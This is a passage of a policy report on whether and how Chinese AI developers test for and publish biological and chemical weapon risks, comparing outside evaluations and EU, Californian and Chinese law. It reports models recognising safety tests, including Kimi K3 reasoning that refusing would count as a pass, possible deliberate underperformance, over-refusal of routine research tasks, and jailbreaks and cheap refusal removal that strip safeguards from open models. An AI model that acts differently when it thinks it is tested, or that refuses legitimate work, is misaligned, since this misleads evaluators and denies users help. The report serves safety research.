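Results from these organisations appear to have no formal effect on the filing process. The Interim Measures and the 2025 standard do not require a provider to submit them, and the Guangzhou guide does not list them among the filing documents. A company could still complete its filing if its model was in the yellow zone for biology, and a CAICT certificate would not exempt a company from filing.

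The results could have some informal influence. Officials can read the published scores and ask a company about them, and CAICT can also pass on what it learns through its links to the ministries. Some of the lawyers Bit Wise interviewed said that unnamed outside agencies test models for the CAC, and one of these institutes could be among those agencies.

Chinese law does not seem to require this kind of testing after launch either. ChinAI cites an interview with Zhang Linghan, a law professor who directs an AI governance institute at the China University of Political Science and Law. Zhang says China's frontier AI regulation does not require regular red teaming and relies mainly on researchers to behave ethically and report problems to the government promptly. Biological and chemical risks may therefore go unreported if researchers never test for them.

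## What outside testers found in Chinese models, and what open weights change

Shanghai AI Lab's biology and chemistry scores only cover models up to mid-2025. Testers outside China have examined much newer ones, including a Kimi model Moonshot released in autumn 2026. They have mostly checked whether the models refuse dangerous biology questions. Fewer have measured what the models can do when they don't refuse, and separate results on chemistry are rare.

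### Two tests of GLM-5.2

Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks, then tested it on biology and cyberattack tasks. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 in both areas. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, including those in dual-use biology. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many of the cyber tasks that SaferAI couldn't finish that benchmark on it.

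A model a few months behind GPT-5.5 in biology would still be very capable. SecureBio tested an early version of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, with OpenAI's biological content filter off. The model scored 52.0% on the Virology Capabilities Test, higher than every expert who had taken it. OpenAI's o3 had already scored well above the experts' average a year earlier. If SaferAI's estimate is right, GLM-5.2 probably outscores a typical virologist on this test.

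That is an inference, since SaferAI's tasks may have covered quite different parts of biology. A direct comparison would be better, and SecureBio opened a public dashboard in June 2026 that makes such comparisons easier. SecureBio runs models from nine companies with the same settings and reports more than a dozen measures.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested GLM-5.2's refusals in more detail. For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers, so no filter on Z.ai's service could affect the results. CAISI asked the model a private set of sensitive biology questions, with and without publicly known jailbreaks, and measured how often it complied fully and how many relevant keywords each answer contained.

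GLM-5.2 complied less often than the other Chinese models in the comparison but much more often than the American ones, GPT-5.5 and several versions of Claude Opus. Its answers also contained more relevant detail than the American models' answers. The jailbreaks didn't help much and often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed.

CAISI was testing safeguards and did not check whether the answers were accurate, so a long, specific and completely wrong answer would have counted as full compliance. The comparison also favoured the American models in one respect, because CAISI tested them with the filters that their developers apply for the general public, while GLM-5.2 had only the refusals it learned in training. The results fairly reflect what someone would encounter when using each model, but they don't show that the American companies are better at training models to refuse, since their filters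 may account for much of the difference.

GLM-5.2 refused some of CAISI's questions but none of SaferAI's tasks. These results are compatible, because a model could reasonably help with many dual-use tasks and still refuse a more obviously dangerous question.

CAISI did not publish an evaluation of biological weapons capability, but Chinese models scored close to American ones on its general science tests. On GPQA Diamond, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4%, Claude Opus 4.8 90.9% and DeepSeek's V4 Pro 90.4%, differences well within the margin of error, while GPT-5.5 scored 95.5%. The gap was a little wider on FrontierScience, a set of olympiad problems in physics, chemistry and biology, where GLM-5.2 scored 74.5% and the two American models scored about 79%.

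### Why a refusal rate can mislead

A model that refused everything about biology would get a perfect score on a test with only dangerous questions, so several newer tests also include legitimate requests.

Wintermute, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating calibrated refusal and safe usefulness in dual-use biology settings*, tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that lets it act as an agent. They used 61 routine research tasks adapted from published papers and 46 fictional tasks that looked like normal research but concealed a hazard. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Many combinations refused routine tasks as often as hazardous ones, which suggests they were reacting to alarming words more than to actual danger.

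In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) isolated the same problem with 141 prompts in 47 groups of three. The prompts in each group describe the task in the same way but differ in biological risk, from harmless to borderline to dual-use. A model should refuse more often as the risk rises. Weidener and colleagues argue that ranking models by their overall refusal rate puts them in the wrong order, because the rate doesn't distinguish models that respond to risk from those that refuse regardless of it.

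SecureBio's refusal test, BioTIER, has 542 prompts, some that a model should refuse and some that it should answer. *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that the open-weight model that refused the most dangerous prompts still refused fewer than half of them. The most capable open-weight models are Chinese, so this result is probably relevant to Chinese models, but the model that refused the most may not be the most capable one.

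When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5, the model sometimes declined a task, offered a safer alternative, and then included part of the answer to the original question. A test that searches for phrases such as "I can't help with that" would count these responses as refusals. CAISI's measure of detail avoids this problem because it is based on what the answer contains.

### Tests of DeepSeek and Kimi models

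Anthropic ran one of the earliest foreign tests of a Chinese model, shortly after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Adler (2025), in *Are We Ready for a ‘DeepSeek for Bioweapons’?*, reports that Anthropic's leaders called it the most concerning model they had tested because it had few if any guardrails against helping with sensitive bioweapons-related tasks, though they said it was not yet very capable in this area. Adler, who used to lead tests for dangerous capabilities at OpenAI, notes that Anthropic has an obvious incentive to criticise a competitor. DeepSeek's own results for R1 without its filter make the criticism of R1's safeguards easier to believe.

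The reassuring part of Anthropic's finding is out of date. Agarwal gave several models the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge. Moonshot's Kimi K3 answered 88.9% correctly, DeepSeek's V4 Pro 86.7% and OpenAI's older GPT-4o 85.0%. The test is saturated, so the small differences mean little, but the scores suggest that Moonshot and DeepSeek removed little of this knowledge from their training data. However, WMDP questions resemble textbook questions, so a model could do well on them by knowing ordinary biology.

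Agarwal's results also show that a filter can badly distort a capability evaluation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 appeared to score only 26.4%, but Anthropic's filter had blocked 757 of the questions, and the model scored 65.1% on the rest. Moonshot's service returned blank answers to 93.1% of the WMDP questions that Agarwal classed as benign, so K3's high score must come from the unfiltered copy of the weights.

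The software company LatchBio tested K3 on practical research tasks, such as analysing genetic data and developing treatments. In its *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3*, K3 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on nearly every benchmark. Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, five months before K3 came out. These benchmarks don't measure help with weapons, but they are a better test than WMDP of whether K3 can do a scientist's work. They suggest a gap of months in biology, as SaferAI found for GLM-5.2.

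Other testers have focused on bypassing the restrictions on Kimi models. In July 2026, the British security firm Mindgard bypassed those on Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm, after which the models discussed biological weapons. Mindgard did not establish whether the information would work, according to the Indian newspaper Mint, which cited a BBC story. Moonshot said it welcomed outside testing, had begun an internal review and was discussing the findings with Mindgard. The result shows a weakness in the safeguards, but it is not evidence that either model can help someone make a weapon.

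Kimi K3.1 Pro, the newest model tested, complied with only 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. But Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, got past its restrictions in every area they tested. A company that published only the first result would be reporting accurately, but would make the model seem much safer than it is.

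### What the government institutes have tested

CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) have the staff and security clearances to run demanding tests for weapons risk, but most of what they have published about Chinese models concerns cyberattacks. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, a week after K3's launch and before Moonshot had released the weights. It reports that K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts and that K3's safeguards did not block the attempts, but it includes nothing on biology or chemistry.

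CAISI's evaluation of an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, covered cyberattacks, software, science and mathematics. UK AISI's first public comparison of open-weight and closed models was also about cyberattacks, and put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro four to seven months behind the leading closed models. That estimate can't be assumed to apply to biology, because developers train models intensively on code and a model can be much better at programming than at laboratory work.

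The institutes may have tested Chinese models on biology without publishing the results. A former State Department official recalls in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but the results stayed inside the government for months. The official also calls American testing of Chinese models slow and sporadic, and notes that until 2026 the British institute had published results only on American models.

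For now, CAISI's test of GLM-5.2 seems to be the most informative government biology test of a recent Chinese model. It measures safeguards, and neither institute has published a figure for how much any Chinese model could help someone with a biological or chemical weapon.

### Models that recognise a test

A refusal is less reassuring if the model refused because it thought it was being tested. Neo Research, the Singapore-based lab, measured how often models recognised its fictional scenarios as tests. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports rates of 60% for Kimi K2.6, 39% for GLM-5.1, 17% for DeepSeek's V4 Pro and almost 80% for Claude Opus 4.5. According to Chow, the Chinese models' rates had been close to zero only months before. Neo Research attributes the rise to the models' growing general capabilities. If that is right, the problem should get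 worse as models improve, wherever their developers are based.

Agarwal found even more test awareness in Kimi K3, which stated that it was in a test in all 100 transcripts that Agarwal read by hand and named the exact type of test in 42. But DeepSeek's V4 Pro recognised the test in only 1% of Agarwal's runs, compared with Neo Research's 17%. Such rates evidently depend heavily on the scenario and on what the tester counts as recognition, so they are poor measures of a model's general tendency to recognise tests.

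These scenarios were about blackmail and similar misconduct. LatchBio examined 2,544 biology runs of Kimi K3 and found that the model referred to the evaluation in about 61% of them. The figure was 28% for Claude Sonnet 5, between 10% and 14% for the GPT-5.6 models, and zero for xAI's Grok 4.5. K3 often tried to work out which answer the test's designer wanted, then looked for a method that would produce it.

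LatchBio then checked whether the wording of its tests had revealed to K3 that it was being tested. It used the biology refusal tasks from Wintermute and colleagues in two versions, one that made the evaluation obvious and one with every mention of grading removed. K3 referred to being tested in 26% of runs with the obvious version and 29% of runs with the other, so removing the clues made no real difference. In one run with no mention of grading, K3 reasoned that a grader was probably checking whether it would provide harmful help and that refusing would therefore count as a pass, and it then refused.

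K3 might have refused anyway, and LatchBio's data don't show how it would have responded if it had believed the request was real. LatchBio detected awareness by searching for keywords in the models' written reasoning, so it would have missed cases where a model recognized the test but didn't mention it. Other models may also recognize tests but mention it less often than K3 does.

Recognising a test doesn't guarantee good behaviour. In Agarwal's blackmail scenario, the unfiltered K3 identified the test in 91% of runs but misbehaved in about a quarter of them.

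A model that recognizes a safeguard test may refuse more than usual, so its refusals may overstate how safe it is in normal use. There is no comparable reason for it to comply more than usual. SaferAI's finding that GLM-5.2 refused nothing is therefore more reliable than K3.1 Pro's 0.3% compliance rate. In a capability evaluation, the concern is instead that a model deliberately does badly. LatchBio found that models tended to score lower in runs where they mentioned the evaluation, but nothing suggests that this was deliberate. Difficult tasks may have made the models more likely to speculate about the grader.

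### What happens to safeguards after a download

Every safeguard on a hosted chatbot is either on the company's servers or in the model's weights, and someone who downloads the model does not get the ones on the servers.

| Safeguard | On the developer's own service | After someone downloads the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Filters on questions and answers | Block or withdraw dangerous exchanges | Gone, unless whoever runs the model adds new ones |
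| Monitoring and account bans | Let the developer notice misuse and cut off the user | Gone |
| Refusal training | Makes the model decline dangerous requests | Still there at first, but further training can remove it |
| Repairs after a jailbreak | Reach every user at once | Reach only people who choose to install the new version |
| Filtering of training data | Leaves gaps in what the model knows | Still there, but new data can fill the gaps |

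Filters can make a large difference to what a model answers while they are in place. Moonshot's filter blocked most of the harmless questions in one of Agarwal's tests. When K3 ran on another company's servers, it refused 86.5% of the unsafe requests in the same test and only 4.0% of the harmless ones. K3's own refusals are therefore quite well judged, at least for the everyday harms that the test mostly covers.

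OpenAI can monitor accounts and cut off users. When Agarwal, a safety researcher, sent some of the WMDP biology questions through OpenAI's service for the audit, OpenAI revoked the access key for prohibited biological use. It could have done the same to someone who intended harm. Moonshot cannot cut off a person running K3 on rented computers.

Removing the refusals takes only a little more work than skipping a filter. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that it requires little expertise or money, and that thousands of versions of advanced open models without guardrails are already available online. Many people who want one therefore won't have to make it themselves. This is why CAISI describes its refusal results for GLM-5.2 as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

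In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues measured how removing refusals affects a model's dangerous abilities. They tested Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, ranging from half a billion to 405 billion parameters, on biochemical and cyber tasks. They ran the tests with and without safeguards and called the difference the "safety gap". The gap was wider for larger models because they have more dangerous knowledge for refusals to block.

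The study includes a Chinese developer's models and measures them as a determined misuser would run them. Qwen 2.5 is old, and newer Chinese models are far larger and more capable. If the pattern still holds, a refusal test of a model as large as Kimi K3 would show even less about what a modified copy could do.

Closed models also have serious weaknesses. The Next Web reports that the research group FAR.AI found hundreds of jailbreaks that worked across many requests on xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Once xAI and Google learn of a problem, they can fix their models for all users at once. Moonshot can fix the weaknesses Mindgard found in K2.6 on its own service, but not in copies people have already downloaded.

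### Can developers leave dangerous knowledge out?

TC260's framework advises developers to exclude sensitive weapons data from training. A model that never learned this information doesn't depend on refusals, which can be removed, to withhold it. Recent evidence on how well this approach works in biology comes largely from specialised models that process genetic sequences rather than ordinary language.

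The developers of one such model, Evo 2, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include humans, other animals and plants. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, reports that researchers later recovered part of the missing ability by training the model further on public data. GovAI concludes that filtering training data slows or deters misusers but does not stop them. This further training used to require experience in computational biology, and GovAI warns that AI coding assistants are lowering that requirement.

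Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, by researchers from Princeton, SecureBio and several other organisations, found that a model may also retain harmful knowledge after its training data is filtered. This knowledge doesn't show in the model's normal output, but people can recover it with common techniques. A plausible reason is that related organisms have much in common, so a model can infer something about the excluded ones from those in its training data. A developer that tested only the model's normal output could wrongly conclude that the filter had worked.

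It is unclear how far these findings apply to chatbots such as Kimi and DeepSeek. A sequence model can regain an ability from a fairly narrow set of public data, whereas advice on laboratory problems draws on a wide range of facts and experience that may be harder to restore. But a chatbot can fill some gaps by reading scientific papers that users give it, which a sequence model can't do.

Filtering training data is still harder to undo than the other safeguards in the table. Someone who downloads a model can immediately run it without its safety filter and can find a version without refusals online, but restoring missing knowledge requires suitable data, computing power and a way to check the result. Those requirements could stop a beginner, the kind of person uplift trials mainly study, but would probably only delay a well-funded group with its own biologists.

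### The case for open weights

Open weights also help people trying to prevent harm. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, because attackers adapt faster than defenders. He points out that a hospital can't change its methods in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

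Both were talking mainly about cyberattacks. In biology, the strongest argument for open models is probably their value to research. Some of the agents that Wintermute and colleagues tested refused as many as 74% of routine tasks, and a scientist who keeps running into refusals could reasonably prefer a model that answers. A laboratory can also run an open model on its own computers, so it doesn't have to send unpublished data or patients' records to a foreign company.

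Open weights also help safety research. CAISI could test GLM-5.2 without Z.ai's permission because the weights were public, and Agarwal had to use a copy of K3 hosted elsewhere to separate the model's behaviour from that of Moonshot's filter. Outsiders rarely get that kind of access to an American frontier model and usually depend on the developer to switch off its filters, as OpenAI did for SecureBio.

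Adler gives two reasons why the danger might be smaller than he fears. Few people want to kill others with biological weapons, and obtaining the materials may be harder than learning the science. He finds neither very comforting. Open weights weaken the first reason, because anyone can download the model, and it is dangerous if even one of those few people does.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes, as a compromise, that developers decide how openly to release each model after rigorously assessing its risks. Tse and colleagues, working with Z.ai, recommend staged releases for similar reasons, and DeepSeek's new policy also ties publication to an assessment. All three approaches depend on testing the model before release with its refusals removed, as a misuser could run it. Dombrowski and colleagues have published their software for this, so Chinese developers could use it on a new model while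 they can still withhold the weights.

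## Why so few results are published

None of the nine developers seems to have explained in public why it publishes so little about biological and chemical risk. Z.ai came closest when it told the Future of Life Institute that it has an internal plan for keeping highly advanced AI safe, but has not published it because the field is changing quickly and the solutions are still uncertain. That answer concerned a general plan, not test results. The other explanations come mostly from journalists, researchers and unnamed people in the industry, and more than one could be true of the same company.

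### Whether developers run the tests

The simplest explanation is that there are no results to publish. In December 2025, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* concluded that DeepSeek did not appear to have done any safety testing before it released V3.2, because the model's documentation mentioned none. Transformer acknowledged that DeepSeek might have tested the model without publishing the results. A lack of published results at launch is especially weak evidence that DeepSeek did no testing, because the company published R1's safety results eight months after releasing that model.

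Better evidence about the labs' priorities comes from *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, in which Graylin, Triolo and colleagues describe what they heard around the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July. According to Graylin, Chinese labs generally treat safety as a matter of compliance rather than a research priority of their own, and attention to misuse for chemical, biological and similar weapons is comparatively limited. A lab that tests only what the rules require would have no reason to run a virology test. But these are impressions from unnamed contacts, and they don't show what any particular company did.

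The Future of Life Institute asked companies to list their teams for technical safety research and gave evaluations of dangerous capabilities as one example of such work. Z.ai listed only a Safety Center with ten or more technical staff, who work on preventing jailbreaks, building classifiers and controlling the online service. These are all safeguards, which suggests that Z.ai has no in-house team for capability evaluations, though it could have hired outsiders to run them.

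Other developers may test privately. DeepSeek says it runs safety assessments and red-team tests throughout development, according to Mint's *As US giants OpenAI and Anthropic warn about risks*. At least one anonymous source has claimed that DeepSeek also tests for dangerous capabilities before releasing a model, but nobody has confirmed this publicly.

The best evidence of private capability evaluations concerns cyberattacks. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent reduced the cyber abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November 2026, and that Moonshot took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. A company can hardly know it has reduced an ability without measuring it. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said that month that models' cyber ability, and soon their biological ability, "will reach a threshold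 where it's actually possible to do harm". Tencent may therefore be measuring biological ability too, but Yao could equally have been relying on other people's tests.

### Reporting to the state

Developers may also give their results to officials instead of the public. They already submit safety assessments when they file a service. Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that it has a 24-hour protocol and contact points with government agencies for emergencies in specific risk areas, such as biology or cyberattacks.

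It is unclear which agency would receive routine reports of test results, as distinct from emergency contacts. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which describes itself as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, is mainly a network that represents China abroad. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that the association did not appear to be set up to test models itself. Shanghai AI Lab has the technical skill, but Triolo sees little public evidence that it can legally demand access to other companies' models before release, or that its findings automatically affect regulatory approval.

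The government has recently gained a stronger reason to ask developers what their models can do. In October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed export controls that, according to Ding and Anderson, could restrict the overseas deployment of "world-leading" language models. Officials would need to know how capable each model is to apply such a rule, but they could rely on general benchmarks without asking about pathogens.

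### Weak models, scarce resources

A developer that thought its models were too far behind to be dangerous might see no point in testing them. None of the nine seems to have said this publicly, but it was a fairly reasonable view until recently. Even Transformer, while criticising DeepSeek, thought V3.2 probably wasn't capable enough to be dangerous.

The assumption that a model is too weak to need a biological test is much harder to defend for the models of 2026. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 is about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, although it scored lower in CAISI's tests. Anthropic had already put stronger protections on a much older model, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025. Ho and Berg write that the company did so as a precaution, partly because its models' knowledge of these weapons kept improving. DeepSeek can't easily claim that V4 matches Anthropic's later models and also assume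 that it is too weak to need the test.

Several people at Chinese labs gave Graylin a different reason. They argued that American chip restrictions undermine safety, because a lab short of computing power has less for testing and is more likely to cut corners. They want the chips, so they have an interest in making this argument. It is also weak for question sets, which need very little computing power. Moonshot reported 45 benchmarks for Kimi K3, and adding one on virology would have taken almost no extra computing power.

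Lack of money is not a convincing explanation either, at least for the larger companies. The Strategist, published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reports that DeepSeek raised $7.4 billion in its first funding round and promised to at least double the size of every department. The laboratory trial with 153 novices cost $1.9 million, about one four-thousandth of the amount DeepSeek raised.

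A shortage of specialists is a more plausible explanation. A company needs biologists to write realistic tasks and judge the answers. Some of the best question sets are also private. Shanghai AI Lab could not get access to the Virology Capabilities Test for its 2025 study, so a Beijing start-up might not be able to either. These obstacles could explain why a company has no expert red teaming or uplift trial to report, but not why it leaves out the public benchmarks that Shanghai AI Lab used.

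### Attackers, critics and export controls

The risk of misuse is a good reason to withhold test questions and detailed answers, but not to withhold everything. A high score could attract people who want to misuse a model, especially one with open weights, but it contains no instructions for making a weapon, and outside testers publish scores for Chinese models anyway.

A bad result could also embarrass the company. Anthropic can report that a model has dangerous knowledge and then describe the filters that keep users from getting it. If Moonshot reported the same thing about a model whose weights anyone can download, readers would ask why it had released them.

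Politics further discourages publication. When American AI leaders called for slower development in September 2026, the state newspaper China Daily described the call as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. A Chinese company that published an alarming result could seem to be helping the United States. Silence has political drawbacks too, though. Transformer argued that DeepSeek's apparent lack of testing strengthened the case for American controls on chip exports.

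China's proposed export controls may give companies another reason not to publish, because outstanding results would give officials evidence that a model is "world-leading". *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (张颖, 2026), an article about European rules, describes a similar problem for developers that commit to the European market, who may run into Chinese limits on sending advanced models abroad. Neither concern can explain why companies published so little before 2026.

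### No rule, and few customers, ask for results

SemiAnalysis favours a legal explanation. According to The Indian Express, SemiAnalysis found that China's binding rules don't require developers to assess a model's capabilities or publish the results. The Future of Life Institute suggests that Chinese companies make fewer voluntary commitments partly because Chinese regulators expect different things of them.

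Customers don't seem to press developers for these results. 张颖 reports that businesses choose Chinese models because the price is low and they can run the models on their own hardware. The software company Lindy cut its costs by about 95% when it moved from Claude to DeepSeek V4. A buyer that wants help with email has little reason to ask how the model performs on virology tests.

But the same is true of most American developers' customers, and several of those developers publish detailed results. Comparing Chinese law with the laws American developers face shows how much the law can explain why so few Chinese results are published.

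### What the EU and California require

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm. It presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The provider must evaluate the model and reduce its risks, including chemical and biological incidents, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

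A voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out one way to comply. Its signatories promise evaluations that are at least state of the art. The methods the Code names include question sets, red teaming and uplift studies, according to the Future of Life Institute. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that signatories must also define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached.

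Under the code, companies send the results to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models. They have to publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce the risks. A company could therefore satisfy the code while telling the public very little.

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, emphasizes publication more. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with chemical or biological weapons that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Developers may redact details to protect trade secrets or public safety.

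| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California's SB 53, as enacted | China's filing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Developers with revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Providers of generative AI services to the public in mainland China |
| Chemical and biological risk | Named | Named | Not named |
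| Who receives the results | The AI Office, and sometimes the public in summary | The public, in summary | The CAC |

SB 53 could face a federal court challenge. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Mondaq's *Winter AI Wrap*. The order did not itself repeal any state law.

### Whether these laws reach Chinese developers

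The AI Act applies to any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Offering a model as a free download can count as placing it on the market. The Act relaxes some duties for open-weight models, but not for those with systemic risk.

The computing threshold may matter more than nationality. DeepSeek reported training V3, the model from which it built R1, on 14.8 trillion tokens (short pieces of text), using 37 billion parameters for each token. A standard estimate multiplies those two numbers together and then by six, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is about a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of California's, so R1 probably fell below both. The Commission can still designate a model below the EU threshold. Newer models such as Kimi K3 are much larger and may well exceed that threshold.

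SB 53 contains no exemption for foreign companies. Alibaba and Tencent earn far more than $500 million a year, so the law would appear to cover them if they trained a large enough model. Some of the start-ups may earn too little for it to apply. Nobody seems to have tested whether California could enforce the law against a company with no presence in the state, and no case against a Chinese developer is publicly known.

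The EU's AI Office gained the power to demand documents, evaluate models and issue fines only on 2 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff days earlier.

The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of requests covered safety, including independent evaluations. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the office. The Commission has not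 named the recipients, so Chinese developers may or may not be among them.

None of the nine was among the first signatories of the Code of Practice in August 2025, and it is unclear whether any has joined since. The clearest sign of European influence is DeepSeek's policy of December 2026. Its title uses the EU's term "systemic risks", and its four main areas, including chemical and biological risks, closely match risks the Commission names. DeepSeek probably had the European rules in mind, but the policy alone doesn't show that the company has complied with them.

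### What developers published before the laws applied

The leading American developers acted before these laws required them to. The first company policy on testing for severe risks dates from September 2023, more than two years before SB 53 took effect. OpenAI later disclosed that its o1-preview model had reached "medium" risk, because it could help experts plan how to reproduce known biological threats. METR counted twelve companies with published policies by December 2025, none of them Chinese.

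Two of the twelve, Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates, are useful to compare with Z.ai because they are also not American. All three companies made the same pledge in Seoul in 2024. Naver and G42 have published policies that cover biological threats, but Z.ai had still not published one by the summer of 2026. Companies can evidently publish without being legally required to.

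A legal duty does not always lead developers to publish results, either. In June 2026, the Future of Life Institute found no mention of biological or chemical tests for Mistral Large 3, a model from the French developer Mistral. The EU's duties existed by then, but the AI Office could not yet enforce them. However, the institute noted that five American developers published or updated fuller frameworks as the European and American deadlines approached. Meta, which had given no results for Llama 4, disclosed that its Muse Spark model reached the "high" threshold for chemical and biological risk before the company added protections.

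Legal duties therefore seem to affect reluctant companies more than the leaders. If so, the lack of a Chinese rule helps explain why so many companies there publish no results, though not publishing is still each company's choice.

### The Chinese approach as a different route to safety

Some observers think the number of published results is a poor measure of China's safety work. CNA says China relies on developers' legal obligations, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, told CNA that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ in how they frame and prioritise them. Triolo argues that foreigners who kept asking where China's AI safety institute was may have been asking the wrong question, because China is spreading the work across many laboratories, institutes and standards bodies.

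This approach has strengths. In 2023, companies delayed their chatbots for months while the CAC finished its rules. According to Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test*, the Future of Life Institute said in its December 2025 index that binding rules on labelling and incident reporting give Chinese companies "stronger baseline accountability" than Western ones in some areas.

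The main objection is that the content tests used in filing measure safeguards, not capability. Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?*, a reply to a *Nature* article praising Chinese AI governance, adds that the safeguards themselves are weak. It asks why China, with so much AI regulation, trails the United States, which has little, on such a basic matter.

State-backed testing has not reliably filled the gap. According to ChinAI, CAICT's safety benchmark covered a wide range of dangers in April 2024, but its update for the first quarter of 2025 reported only on hallucination (false statements by models). CAICT has since added frontier risks.

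On biological and chemical weapons, the objection is stronger than the defence, because a Chinese filing can be complete without any assessment of these risks. The EU requires providers to assess them. Under its code, most results also go to a regulator in confidence, so confidential reporting is not in itself the problem.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

| Explanation | What would support it | What would count against it |
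|---|---|---|
| Developers don't run the tests | Former staff or court documents describing a release with no biological test | Internal results dated before a release |
| They test privately | Contractors confirming that they tested a model before launch | A developer admitting that it had no results when a regulator asked |
| They report to the state | An official form or notice that asks for capability results | Officials saying that they have never received any |
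| They think their models are too weak | Developers starting to publish as their models catch up | Continued silence about a model that its developer calls the world's best |
| They lack money or expertise | Start-ups publishing once they get specialists or free access to private tests | Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent staying as silent as the start-ups |
| They fear attackers or critics | Developers sharing results with trusted foreign testers but not the public | Developers publishing alarming cyber results but nothing on biology |
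| No rule or customer asks | More publication soon after a new rule, mainly by the companies it covers | No change after regulators start enforcing a rule |

The AI Office could produce some of this evidence first. Mondaq explains that the office can evaluate a model itself if the provider's answers are inadequate. It wouldn't need the developer's help if the model's weights are open, but it may keep its findings confidential.
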